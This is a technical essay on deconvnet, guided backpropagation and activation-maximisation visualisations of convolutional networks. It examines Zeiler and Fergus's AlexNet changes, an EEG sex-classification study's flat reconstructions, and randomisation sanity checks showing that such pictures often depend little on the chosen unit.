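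Projecting the same activation with a deconvnet and with guided backpropagation shows how much the units that did not fire contribute to the deconvnet's picture. The two methods differ only in that guided backpropagation blocks the signal at those units, so any difference between the raw reconstructions comes from them.

### Activation maximisation on a dead filter

If activation maximisation targets a filter's response after the ReLU and the filter does not fire on the starting noise, the gradient is zero. Without a regulariser, the final image is therefore the unchanged starting noise.

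A regulariser changes the picture even when the filter does not fire, so the picture can look like a result. Suppose the input starts as white noise, with equal expected power at all frequencies, and the regulariser penalises squared differences between neighbouring samples. Each step multiplies the amplitude of a wave by 1 − 4c sin²(ω/2), where c is the step size times the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.001 and 100 samples per second, 400 steps leave about 17 times more power at 5 hertz than at 40. The spectrum slopes downwards like that of an ordinary EEG, even though the filter contributed nothing. Truong and colleagues also used 400 steps, with different penalties that likewise favour small and smooth signals.

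A filter that is dead on the data may still fire on an artificial input. The filter (−1, 2, −1) with a bias of −11 never fires on values between 0 and 5, but the patch (0, 6, 0) gives a response of 1. If the starting noise contains such a patch, activation maximisation will strengthen it and produce a clear pattern that never occurs in the real data. Maximising the response before the ReLU has a similar effect because it gives a usable gradient even for a dead filter. The picture then shows which pattern the filter's weights match, but not that the network uses them.

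Recording the filter's response at the start and the end separates these cases. If both responses are zero, the picture contains no information about the filter except that it did not fire. If the final response is positive, its size can be compared with the filter's responses to real inputs.

### What Zeiler and Fergus changed in AlexNet

The deconvnet's best-known success is the redesign of AlexNet by Zeiler and Fergus. They noticed a shortage of middle frequencies in AlexNet's first-layer filters and two other problems.

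"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" reports that some first-layer features looked "dead" and that the second-layer pictures showed aliasing, in which a fast wave appears as a slow one because the samples are too far apart. It attributes the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. On an image 224 pixels wide, this stride leaves about 56 samples across, enough for waves of up to 28 cycles. A wave of 50 cycles looks like one of 6 cycles in the feature map, so the second layer cannot distinguish fine stripes from broad bands. A stride of 2 leaves 112 samples, enough to keep the 50-cycle wave distinct.

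With the smaller 7×7 filters and a stride of 2 in the first two layers, the first-layer features became more distinctive, fewer of them looked "dead", and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures.

They found another fault while training their own model, in which a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest. To correct this, they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1 to bring it back to that limit. A filter at 0.4, for example, would have all its weights divided by four. This changes the balance between filters but not the shape of each one's frequency response.

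On the ImageNet validation images, the errors were:

| Network | Best guess wrong | Label not in top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The improvement of 2.1 percentage points in the first column is substantial, given that removing one of AlexNet's large fully connected layers changed that error by only half a point. But the revised network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, where the original had split its filters between two processors, so the filter size and stride may account for only part of the gain.

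The deconvnet also contributed less to the diagnosis than it might seem, because the missing middle frequencies, the dominant filters and the "dead" features were all visible in the first-layer weights, which can be inspected without a deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus give no count of the "dead" features and report no test of whether they fired, so the label describes how the filters looked. A filter with almost no visible pattern could still give a constant positive output if its bias is positive.

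Only the aliasing was found in a deconvnet picture, and the backward pass may have caused some of it. Inserting zeros at a stride of 4 turns a 6-cycle wave in the feature map into waves of 6, 50, 62 and 106 cycles, some of which the transposed filter then weakens. This happens whether or not the forward pass aliased any frequencies. A smaller stride creates fewer copies of the wave, so the second-layer pictures could have become cleaner even if the classifier had not improved.

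This is still the best evidence that the method is useful. The pictures suggested a specific fault with a known cause in the stride, and the revised network made fewer errors on images it had not trained on, so Zeiler and Fergus did not rely on the cleaner pictures as proof.

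## The study of brain recordings (EEG) that reported flattened reconstructions

Truong and colleagues wanted to find which features of an EEG recording a network uses to tell male from female participants. Truong, Milham and colleagues (2021) had already built the network in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Applied to Electroencephalography*, using eyes-closed resting recordings from 1,574 people aged 5 to 22, half of them female. They trained it on 885 of these people, used 492 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 197.

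Each input is an array of 24 channels by 256 time points, or two seconds at 128 samples per second. A band-pass filter had removed nearly everything below 0.25 hertz and above 25 hertz. Six convolutional layers, conv1 to conv6, slide their filters over the array, and two fully connected layers turn the result into one output for male and one for female.

The network in the visualisation study classified 80.6% of the two-second samples correctly, and 85.1% of people when it combined 40 samples from each. A smaller version of VGG-16 did slightly better on the same recordings (83.1% and 87.0%).

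### Theta and alpha in the other methods

The first of the three methods was to find the samples that most strongly activated each output. The top samples were not always plausible brain activity; one contained strong drifts, probably from eye movements. Truong and colleagues therefore added up the activations for each person and compared the 20 highest-scoring people in each of four groups: correctly classified males and females, and misclassified males and females. The spectra of the two correctly classified groups differed at all frequencies, but most near 10 hertz, in the alpha band. The two misclassified groups differed most in the theta band (4 to 8 hertz) and at 20 to 23 hertz.

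For the second method, activation maximisation, they synthesised 20 inputs for each output. Only the male inputs had a distinct peak at 7 to 8 hertz. They also synthesised an input for each convolutional filter. The inputs for conv1 had a smooth, falling spectrum like that of raw EEG, and theta and alpha contributed more in deeper layers.

The third method was the deconvnet, which the study called "reverse convolution". This method was applied only to convolutional layers, so the study used saliency maps for the two outputs. A saliency map gives the absolute value of the gradient at each point of the input. After the 30% of values with the lowest saliency were replaced by linear interpolation, the spectrum of the resulting signal emphasised theta and alpha frequencies in many samples.

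However, interpolation favours slow waves wherever it is applied. When a single value is replaced by the average of its two neighbours, a 7.5-hertz wave keeps 93% of its height at that point, but a 20-hertz wave keeps only 56%. Masking random points would also have shifted the balance towards theta and alpha, and the study does not include a comparison with random masking.

The saliency maps for the male and female outputs also emphasised the same frequencies in every sample. Truong and colleagues took this to mean that the same frequencies separate the classes in both directions. But each training step pushes the weights of the two competing outputs in opposite directions, so their gradients should end up with opposite signs and nearly equal absolute values. The agreement between the maps is therefore not additional evidence that these frequencies separate the classes.

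They concluded from this that the network relies mostly on the theta band. Males and females in the validation data differed at 5 to 8 hertz and in the alpha band, so the network could have used these differences.

### What the reconstructions looked like

Two results from the deconvnet did not fit this account. Some layers had filters that did not respond to the samples, and in conv6 very few of the 100 filters were active. The reconstructions from the active filters had a "more uniform frequency distribution" than the inputs from activation maximisation, as if the network weighted all frequencies about equally.

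The published spectra cover 1 to 30 hertz and include only active filters. Each spectrum is an average over all channels and over the reconstructions from ten samples. The caption describes these samples as randomly selected, while the methods section describes them as the "best" samples from the first method. Both descriptions may be true if the ten were drawn at random from the best samples. The selection matters because unusual samples, such as those with eye movements, could activate different filters and produce different switches.

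It is also unclear whether each reconstruction started from a single neuron's activation or a whole feature map. The written procedure keeps one neuron and sets the rest of the layer to zero, but the published spectra are for whole filters. If Truong and colleagues projected whole feature maps, the input's steep spectrum would have carried over, and the result would be flat only if the filters favoured high frequencies. The calculations below follow the written procedure and assume a single activation.

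### How much time each layer covers

Truong and colleagues do not explain the flat spectra, so readers have to infer any cause from the architecture, starting with how much of the recording each unit covers.

The receptive fields of conv5 and conv6 are 94 and 110 samples, not the 110 and 142 given earlier. The earlier figures follow from the architecture table, which lists 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2 after each of the first four layers. But the fourth pooling layer can't have a 2×2 window, because its input has only one row. A stride of 1 in that layer and 19 positions in conv6 give exactly the network's total of 12,713,934 trainable parameters. A stride of 2 would leave 8 positions and fewer than half as many parameters.

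| Layer | Receptive field | Duration | Frequency resolution | Fastest wave in the feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 3 samples | 0.02 s | 43 Hz | 64 Hz |
| conv2 | 8 samples | 0.06 s | 16 Hz | 32 Hz |
| conv3 | 18 samples | 0.14 s | 7.1 Hz | 16 Hz |
| conv4 | 70 samples | 0.55 s | 1.8 Hz | 8 Hz |
| conv5 | 94 samples | 0.73 s | 1.4 Hz | 8 Hz |
| conv6 | 110 samples | 0.86 s | 1.2 Hz | 8 Hz |

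One cycle of a 7.5-hertz wave lasts 17 samples. A conv1 unit covers less than a fifth of that and a conv2 unit about half. A conv3 unit covers one full cycle, which is enough to produce a broad hump in the spectrum but not a peak narrow enough to separate theta from alpha. A reconstruction from an isolated activation in the first three layers therefore could not show a distinct theta peak, even if the network used only theta.

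Short filters also make the reconstruction's spectrum flatter than that of EEG. A conv1 filter with three equal weights, which smooths the signal, passes about 6 times as much power at 1 hertz as at 30. A recording whose power falls with the square of the frequency has 900 times as much at 1 hertz as at 30, so the reconstruction would look nearly level next to it. Other sets of three weights can produce a steep rise, so the filters' short length explains the absence of peaks better than it explains an exactly flat curve.

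### The deeper layers need another explanation

The units in conv4 to conv6 cover enough time to separate theta from alpha, but their feature maps have only 16 values per second and so cannot represent a wave faster than 8 hertz. The network can still use faster rhythms, because a lower filter can respond to a 20-hertz burst and pass on a slower signal that marks when it occurred. In a reconstruction, however, everything above 8 hertz has to come from the deconvnet enlarging the maps and applying the lower filters.

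The reconstruction steps can hide a theta rhythm. If a conv6 unit returns a 7-hertz pattern to the conv4 level and the switches are regular, unpooling adds copies at 9, 23 and 25 hertz, and others beyond the plotted range. Irregular switches would add power at the frequencies in between, and rectification would add harmonics. The lower filters then determine the strength of each component. A unit that responds only to theta could therefore have a reconstruction with power at most frequencies from 1 to 30 hertz.

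The band-pass filter gives this explanation some support. It left the recordings with almost no power above 25 hertz, so if the reconstructions stay flat up to 30 hertz, their power between 25 and 30 hertz cannot simply have passed through from the input. The same cut-off casts doubt on one activation-maximisation result. Some filters in conv4 and conv5 appeared to respond differently above 25 hertz, and Truong and colleagues suggest that the network may use these frequencies as features or to flag artifacts, but the training data contained almost nothing at those frequencies for the network to learn from.

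A flat spectrum could also be a true property of the weights. Training may have weakened the response to slow waves because unrelated background activity is strongest at low frequencies. Of the possible causes, only this one depends on what the network learned.

Finally, averaging over channels may have flattened the curves. A single conv1 activation produces values in only 3 of the 24 channels and leaves the other 21 blank. If the software averages in decibels, these blanks have the same effect as silent filters, and a 30-decibel difference in the three active channels shrinks to less than 4 decibels. Truong and colleagues do not say how they treated blank channels.

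Some channels stay blank in the deeper layers too. Each pooling layer drops the last row when the number of rows is odd, and the losses add up. According to the layer sizes, a unit in conv4 or above receives input from only the first 18 channels, so the last six cannot affect the classification. An average over "all channels" of a deep reconstruction therefore includes at least six that are always empty.

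### Were the conv6 filters dead?

Ten samples are too few to tell a dead filter from one that fires rarely, but the training method makes dead filters plausible. Truong and colleagues used the PyTorch library to train their network with Adamax, a variant of Adam, and a "decay" setting of 0.001. PyTorch's only decay setting for Adamax is an L2 penalty on the weights. Mehta and colleagues found many dead filters in networks trained using Adam with such a penalty, and some filters in conv6 may have died in the same way.

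The network still classified four out of five samples correctly, so evidently either the few active filters carried enough information or different samples activated different filters. Counting how often each filter fired over the 39,868 validation samples would distinguish the two. It would also show how many filters each conv6 spectrum represents, which matters because a curve based on five filters is weak evidence about a layer of 100.

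### Activation maximisation has a slope of its own

The reconstructions looked unusually uniform compared with the results of activation maximisation, so the contrast depends on both methods. Truong and colleagues wrote that unconstrained maximisation tends to produce unrealistic high-frequency patterns. To prevent this, they added a total-variation penalty, an L1 penalty and random shifts of the input (jitter). They then measured the frequencies in the result.

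Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values. A wave of amplitude A and frequency f rises and falls by a total of 4A in each cycle, so its total variation is 4Af per second. The penalty is therefore four times as large for a 20-hertz wave as for a 5-hertz wave of the same amplitude. If the penalty uses squared differences instead, it is about 15 times as large at 128 samples per second. Unless the network responds correspondingly more strongly to the fast wave, the optimisation will favour the slow one.

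In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) search for an input that produces a desired response and also looks like a natural photograph, using total variation as a rough measure of naturalness. Penalising total variation encourages patches of constant brightness. The standard form of the penalty left isolated spikes in their images. Penalising large differences more heavily removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

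In a recording, the equivalent of constant patches is a series of level stretches with sudden jumps between them. The power of a single jump falls with the square of the frequency, which is roughly the shape of an ordinary EEG spectrum. The "clean inverse spectral curve" that Truong and colleagues found for conv1 could therefore come from the penalty rather than from any frequency selectivity in the filter. The filter's three weights are in any case too few to produce such a slope by themselves.

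The L1 penalty is a less likely cause, because it shrinks all values towards zero and tends to leave a few large ones, and an isolated spike has equal power at all frequencies. Jitter may matter more. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that it gives crisper images and counteracts the downsampling in the early layers. Jitter also keeps the optimisation from building up a pattern at fixed positions on the pooling grid. The deconvnet does not use jitter, so it keeps any high frequencies that come from the grid.

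The strength of the penalty also affects how smooth the result looks. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gave less weight to matching the response and more to naturalness, their reconstructions of a middle layer of AlexNet became visibly cleaner. Truong and colleagues tried several settings but do not report the strength they chose, so it is hard to estimate how much of the slope the penalty caused.

The penalties alone may have determined some channels of the synthetic inputs. The last six of the 24 channels do not affect the male and female outputs, so in the inputs synthesised for those outputs, only the penalties could change the starting noise in these six channels. An average over all 24 channels would include them.

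*Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (van Putten, Olbrich and Arns, 2018) provides a rough comparison. It used recordings from 1,308 adults to train the network that Truong, Milham and colleagues later tried to rebuild. It also synthesised inputs for each filter by following the gradient, but mentions no smoothness penalty. The inputs for the first two layers had the flat spectrum of white noise, while those for layers 3 to 6 peaked in the beta band, which the paper defines as 12 to 25 hertz.

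The first-layer result is what we would expect if the slope in the later study came from the penalties. However, the comparison was not controlled, since the participants, preprocessing and trained weights also differed. It does show that methods other than the deconvnet can produce a flat spectrum in the early layers.

The two studies also differ on which rhythm distinguishes the sexes. van Putten and colleagues named beta activity as a main feature, whereas Truong and colleagues named theta. The participants' ages or the visualisation methods could account for this. In layer 4 of the earlier network, the pooling grid repeats 16 times per second, which is inside the beta band, so gradient ascent without jitter might create a peak there. In layers 5 and 6 the grid repeats 8 times per second, so only its harmonics at 16 and 24 hertz fall inside the band. The grid of layer 3 repeats 32 times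 per second and cannot explain the beta peak in that layer. Beta power was also informative in the earlier study's data, where a simple classifier that used only beta power reached 70% accuracy, compared with 81% for the network.

The smoothness penalty undermines Truong and colleagues' theta result less. The penalty applied equally to the male and female inputs and favours a slope over a peak, so it would not by itself produce a peak at 7 to 8 hertz in only one of them.

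### Other deconvnets for EEG

Other researchers have obtained deconvnet reconstructions of EEG that were not flat. Monteiro, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating an Integrated Sensor Fusion System for Mental Fatigue Assessment*, trained networks to detect fatigue in people piloting a simulated ship. For one participant, they projected the strongest activations in each layer back to six channels of EEG, also at 128 samples per second. The reconstructions from the early layers followed the amplitude of the input, while those from the fifth layer oscillated at between 12 and 16 hertz.

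Their network had longer filters, with 9 samples in the last two layers, and used average pooling instead of max pooling. If each pooling layer halved the length of the map, a fifth-layer unit covered 242 samples, or 1.9 seconds, more than twice as much as a conv6 unit in Truong and colleagues' network. Average pooling has no switches, so it avoids one source of irregular high frequencies. The result shows that a deconvnet on raw EEG does not always return a flat spectrum.

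The study does not show that the fifth layer had learned to detect 12 to 16 hertz. With 8 values per second, the layer's maps can represent waves only up to 4 hertz, and copies of these waves would fall between 12 and 16 hertz. Reversing the average pooling weakens the copies but does not remove all of them. Monteiro and colleagues show waveforms for one person and report no control for this effect.

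In *Learning Representations from EEG with Deep Recurrent-Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bashivan, Yeasin and colleagues (2015) converted EEG recordings from a memory task into images of the scalp, with three colour channels for power in the theta, alpha and beta bands. They reported "strong frequency selectivity" in many filters. Some filters responded to theta or beta at the front of the head and others to alpha further back, in line with earlier research on memory load.

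This does not contradict the flat reconstructions, because the frequencies were already separate before the network received them. A first-layer filter of any size could select theta by giving the other two colours weights near zero. Bashivan and colleagues also reversed the pooling by smooth interpolation instead of switches, and illustrated only filters with a clear interpretation. Their pictures can show which band a filter favours, but not whether a deconvnet preserves a rhythm in a raw recording.

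Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017), in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, used a different method to analyse a network trained on raw EEG and found that individual stages specialised in alpha, beta and high gamma, a much faster band. This makes it less plausible that such networks generally weight all frequencies equally, although the network in that study had a different task and architecture.

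### Missing controls and replication

Truong and colleagues did not run the deconvnet on a network with random weights, which would have tested whether the learned weights helped flatten the spectra. If the same architecture gave equally flat spectra before training, short filters and unpooling would be enough to explain them.

The study also does not plot the spectrum of the ten input samples alongside the reconstructions. It gives average spectra for males and females in the validation set, but in a separate figure and for different samples. Without the input spectrum as a baseline, the description "more uniform" is based only on a visual comparison with activation maximisation, whose penalties favour a downward slope.

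The study gives no figures for individual filters. It does not report how many were active in each layer, how steep their spectra were or how much the spectra varied. The average curve could be flat because every filter's curve was flat, or because the filters had peaks in different places.

Truong, Milham and colleagues trained the network ten times from different random weights to estimate its accuracy, so the resulting networks could have been compared, but the visualisation study describes only one model. Later work has returned to the classification task. *Predicting Sex From EEG* (Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues, 2020) follows up an earlier network of this kind, and *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* uses the task as a benchmark. But a second network that classifies equally well could have different filters and silent units, so success at the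 task does not replicate the reconstructions.

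## How much of the picture comes from the input rather than the chosen unit

A deconvnet's picture depends on the activation the researcher chooses and on the switches from the forward pass. If the switches matter much more, two different filters will give nearly the same picture for the same photograph, and neither picture will describe its filter well.

### Eight ways to run a network backwards

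In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the influence of the input from that of the chosen unit. Besides the switches, the forward pass can supply ReLU masks, which record which units fired. The gradient and guided backpropagation use these masks, but the deconvnet does not.

They tested all eight combinations of two ways of reversing max pooling and four ways of reversing a ReLU on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. A pooled value could return either to the position recorded in its switch or to the centre of its window. At a ReLU, the signal could pass unchanged, or go through the mask, the deconvnet's rectifier or both.

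The fossil's edges appeared only with the deconvnet's rectifier. Switches made the pictures only slightly clearer than centre positions did. Guided backpropagation without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet with switches.

A deconvnet needs switches because it has no masks to use instead. Springenberg and colleagues showed this with their network without pooling. After training, they replaced its strides with 2×2 max pooling to obtain switches, then compared guided backpropagation and the deconvnet with and without them. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while the deconvnet failed completely without switches.

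"Striving for Simplicity" acknowledges that the late change to the network may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in a network trained with max pooling from the start. The paper attributes the failure to the variety of patterns that excite a high-layer unit, which no single picture can represent without an image to select one. That may be right, but it also means the recognisable structure in a high-layer picture depends on the switches.

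Switches also hold a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained separate networks to rebuild photographs from a classifier's output, with access to its switches, its masks or both. The error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and adding the masks reduced it by a further 15%.

### Same photograph, different unit

In their most direct test, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the switches and masks. They then used the same switches and masks to project back from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of positive values in all the units. The pictures barely differed with the deconvnet, the gradient or guided backpropagation, particularly when the projection started from the class outputs instead of the last pooling layer. The comparison is by eye, but a random mixture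 describes any single unit so poorly that even a rough resemblance is evidence that the picture depends little on the chosen unit.

Zeiler and Fergus's pictures differ from filter to filter, and the nine pictures for one filter often share a subject. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the search for strong responses has already selected images that represent the filter. If the nine photographs that excite a filter most all show dogs, the backward pass will produce nine pictures with dogs' faces even if it ignores which filter it started from. The deconvnet's own contribution is to emphasise some parts of each photograph over others.

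Deconvolution pictures made from the class outputs separate the main object from the background poorly. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. They passed each picture to a standard segmentation program and measured how much the resulting region overlapped the outlined one, as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

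| Starting picture (AlexNet) | Overlap | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% | 82.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 75.9% |
| The same blurred blob for every photograph | 46.3% | 79.0% |

The deconvnet did about as well as a blob that contains no information about the photograph. Its pictures show the background's edges almost as strongly as the object's.

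Pictures from the last pooling layer seem to single out one region. To find out why, Mahendran and Vedaldi removed the switches and masks from a backward pass through VGG-16 and then gave the filters random weights. The response still covered the unit's receptive field and faded towards the sides, so this apparent selectivity comes from the architecture. The experiment concerns only the extent of the response and does not show that random and trained filters produce the same details.

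### Edges without the original power

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the switches and masks to the phases in a Fourier transform, which give the position of each wave in an image. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the image visible. Switches likewise record where a filter responded but not how strongly. The deconvnet's rectifier also preserves part of the phase, because it keeps the returning signal positive, like the forward maps, and changing the sign of a wave shifts its phase by half a cycle.

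A photograph can keep its edges with any power spectrum, even a flat one, as long as its phases are unchanged. We therefore can't infer from a recognisable picture that its spectrum came from the photograph, or from an unusual spectrum that the photograph contributed little.

This may apply to the EEG reconstructions of Truong and colleagues. The reconstructions are unlikely to be plain copies of the input, because their spectra are flat, but the timing of their peaks could still have come from the ten recordings.

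### How random filters can return an image

Nie and colleagues explain mathematically why the choice of unit matters so little. They start with guided backpropagation in a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer of class outputs. All weights are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of c. The argument has five steps:

1. At each position, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired there and have a positive weight to the chosen class, each multiplied by that weight.
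2. Every filter that fired has a positive dot product with the image patch y at that position. The parts of these filters that lie along the patch all have the same sign and add up, while the other parts point in random directions and cancel.
3. The average over many filters, counting those that did not fire as zero, is therefore a small copy of the patch, (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y.
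4. The class weights are independent of the filters, so they change only the overall scale, and every class gives the same picture.
5. The overlapping copies of the patches add up to the image.

Eight filters of length 1, with directions 45 degrees apart, are enough to show this for patches of two values. On the patch (3, 1), the filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fire. Their sum is about (2.41, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch, although none of the four filters does.

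The deconvnet adds up all eight, whether or not they fired. With equal class weights, the sum is (0, 0), and with random weights it is a random vector unrelated to the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that, without pooling, the deconvnet's picture in such a network is approximately random noise.

With max pooling, deconvolution gives a result similar to that of guided backpropagation, because most switches point to positions that fired. The resemblance is only partial, because windows without a positive response still let false patterns through, and windows with several positive responses keep only one.

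Even for guided backpropagation, the fifth step requires all patches to have the same length. Real patches vary in length, and dividing by ‖y‖ makes a faint patch appear as strongly as one with the same pattern and twice the brightness. The theorem therefore predicts an image with evened-out contrast rather than an exact copy.

It also requires many filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number grows with filter size, and that about a thousand 3×3 filters are enough for an error below 0.1 on a colour image. A random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels already gave a recognisable picture of a cat with guided backpropagation, while the deconvnet gave noise until they added max pooling. A fully connected network needs far more filters because each one covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64×64 pixels, such a network did worse than a convolutional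 one with 64 filters.

In a deeper network, the signal that returns to the first layer takes the place of the class weights. If all layers are wide and have random weights, the entries of this signal are also roughly independent with a mean of zero, so the same argument applies. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine details of the cat.

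### What training changes

Trained filters aren't spread evenly over all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without edges excites few of them and largely disappears from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. The trained weights determine which patches remain, so the picture depends on the network, though not necessarily on the chosen class.

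Their explanation for why different classes give the same picture is less convincing. They plotted the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16, found very similar histograms, and concluded that all units in the layer send back nearly the same picture. But a histogram shows how often each weight occurs, not which input it applies to, so two units could have identical histograms and respond to opposite halves of the image.

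The better evidence comes from experiments by Nie and colleagues, who made pictures for two randomly chosen classes from each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two pictures. In VGG-16, with either random or trained weights, the average distance was much smaller for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

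A large distance does not show that the gradient marks the right pixels. The distance was also large in the random network, which had not learned any classes, and two pictures of noise are always far apart. Two gradients can highlight the same part of a photograph and still differ greatly from pixel to pixel, which may explain why the gradient seemed to change so little when Mahendran and Vedaldi switched units.

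In another test, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the trained VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed greatly, while the other two pictures barely changed. The test used only one image, and a correct picture of an early filter should also have barely changed, because the pixels were almost the same.

Nie and colleagues then randomised only some of VGG-16's weights and tested guided backpropagation but not the deconvnet. When all convolutional layers up to the first layer of the fifth block kept their trained weights and all layers above it were random, the picture looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. Randomising only the first layer made the picture blurry. With a random layer in the third block, the picture was sharp but kept much of the background, and with one in the fifth block the background was gone. Early layers therefore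 seem to matter more to these pictures than late ones.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones, starting at the class outputs and working down, and compared the pictures before and after. A picture that stays the same cannot help find faults in what the network learned. The gradient pictures changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not, even when the whole network was random.

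"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their guided backpropagation maps differed somewhat from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, so a viewer could have taken them for a sensible explanation.

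An edge detector, which uses no network, gave pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues trace part of the resemblance to convolution. In a network that sums the rectified responses of one 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units fired. In a uniform region, the same units fire around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the firing pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient even if the filter is random.

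One of their results, that guided backpropagation pictures stay identical when early layers are random, came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie*. With the bug fixed, the pictures still don't depend on the last layers, but they do depend on the early ones. This agrees with the results of Nie and colleagues on a partly random VGG-16.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the deconvnet on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images for each. Its pictures, like those of some other methods, stayed nearly the same when the researchers randomised later layers or chose a different class. They then started the backward pass from pairs of random signals and measured the cosine similarity between the two signals at each layer (1 means they point in the same direction). The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for all the failing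 methods, including the deconvnet. At that level, the starting signal affects little more than the picture's overall strength.

They prove that this must happen for a related rule that sends back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Applying it twice more raises the similarity to 0.98 and then 0.997. If the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 2) instead, the signals stay perpendicular however many times the matrix is applied.

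This proof does not cover the deconvnet, because its filters contain negative weights. Sixt and colleagues say that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation fail in a different way, and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. But the deconvnet's rectifier has a similar effect, because it leaves only positive values, and two unrelated lists of positive values are always somewhat similar. In a wide network with random weights and no pooling, the expected similarity between two unrelated signals is 0.32 after one rectifier, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.92 after 15, the number in VGG-16. The measured value of 0.99 suggests that trained weights or shared switches make the signals even more similar.

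Several of the best-known results therefore concern guided backpropagation and apply to the deconvnet only by analogy.

| Test | Included the deconvnet? | Result for the method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Different unit, same switches and masks (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Yes | Barely changed in deep layers |
| No switches (Springenberg and colleagues) | Yes | Failed in high layers |
| Different class, 10,000 images (Nie and colleagues) | Yes | Changed little |
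| Altered panda (Nie and colleagues) | Yes | Almost unchanged |
| Partly random VGG-16 (Nie and colleagues) | No | Early layers mattered most |
| Random weights and shuffled labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | No | Little or no change, partly due to a bug |
| Random layers, classes and starting signals (Sixt and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly independent of later layers |

### The occlusion check

Zeiler and Fergus had already offered evidence that their pictures were right. They moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activity of the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to each. When the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture, the activity fell sharply. They concluded that the picture "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map" and that the result validated their other pictures too.

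The occlusion check supports the location shown in the deconvolution picture. In the first photograph, the picture showed a dog's face, and covering the face reduced the feature map's activity. But the feature map already shows roughly where the filter fired, and an ordinary crop of the photograph around that place would pass the same check. The check does not test the details inside the region, such as which edges the filter depends on or which frequencies it responds to most strongly.

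A correct location also doesn't show what the classifier relies on. In the second photograph, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to text on a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In the third, the map responded to people's faces while the classifier was most sensitive to a dog.

### Are the randomisation tests fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. When a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good picture from a trained network and a meaningless one from a random network may both show that object. They therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks on labels that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced a different-looking picture for a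 random network, so it passed the revised test, as did the plain gradient.

This is consistent with partial image recovery, since training on a different task changes which patches the convolutional layers let through. It shows that a guided backpropagation picture can reflect what a whole network has learned, but not that two units in one network give different pictures, so it does not contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi's result.

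*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is similarly favourable to pictures from modified backward rules. It argues that they represent the input information the network used in its decision and should not be read as scores of each pixel's importance.

Randomising a network from the top down also leaves the lower layers unchanged at first, so they respond to the image exactly as before and their switches and masks stay the same. Any method that uses these switches and masks will therefore produce somewhat similar pictures before and after the upper layers are randomised. This does not explain the deconvnet's insensitivity to the chosen class, but it means that similarity alone is a poor measure of how bad a method is. The gradient uses the same switches and masks and still changes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with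 image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. The failure of guided backpropagation remains a standard warning, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it as the example of what can go wrong with modified rules.

### Why early filters are a separate case

Most of these tests start at or near the class outputs, and the signal then passes through every rectifier and pooling layer in the network. A picture of a second-layer filter starts much lower and does not use the layers above, so randomising them cannot change it. That lack of change would be a failure in an explanation of a classification, but it is correct for a picture of a filter.

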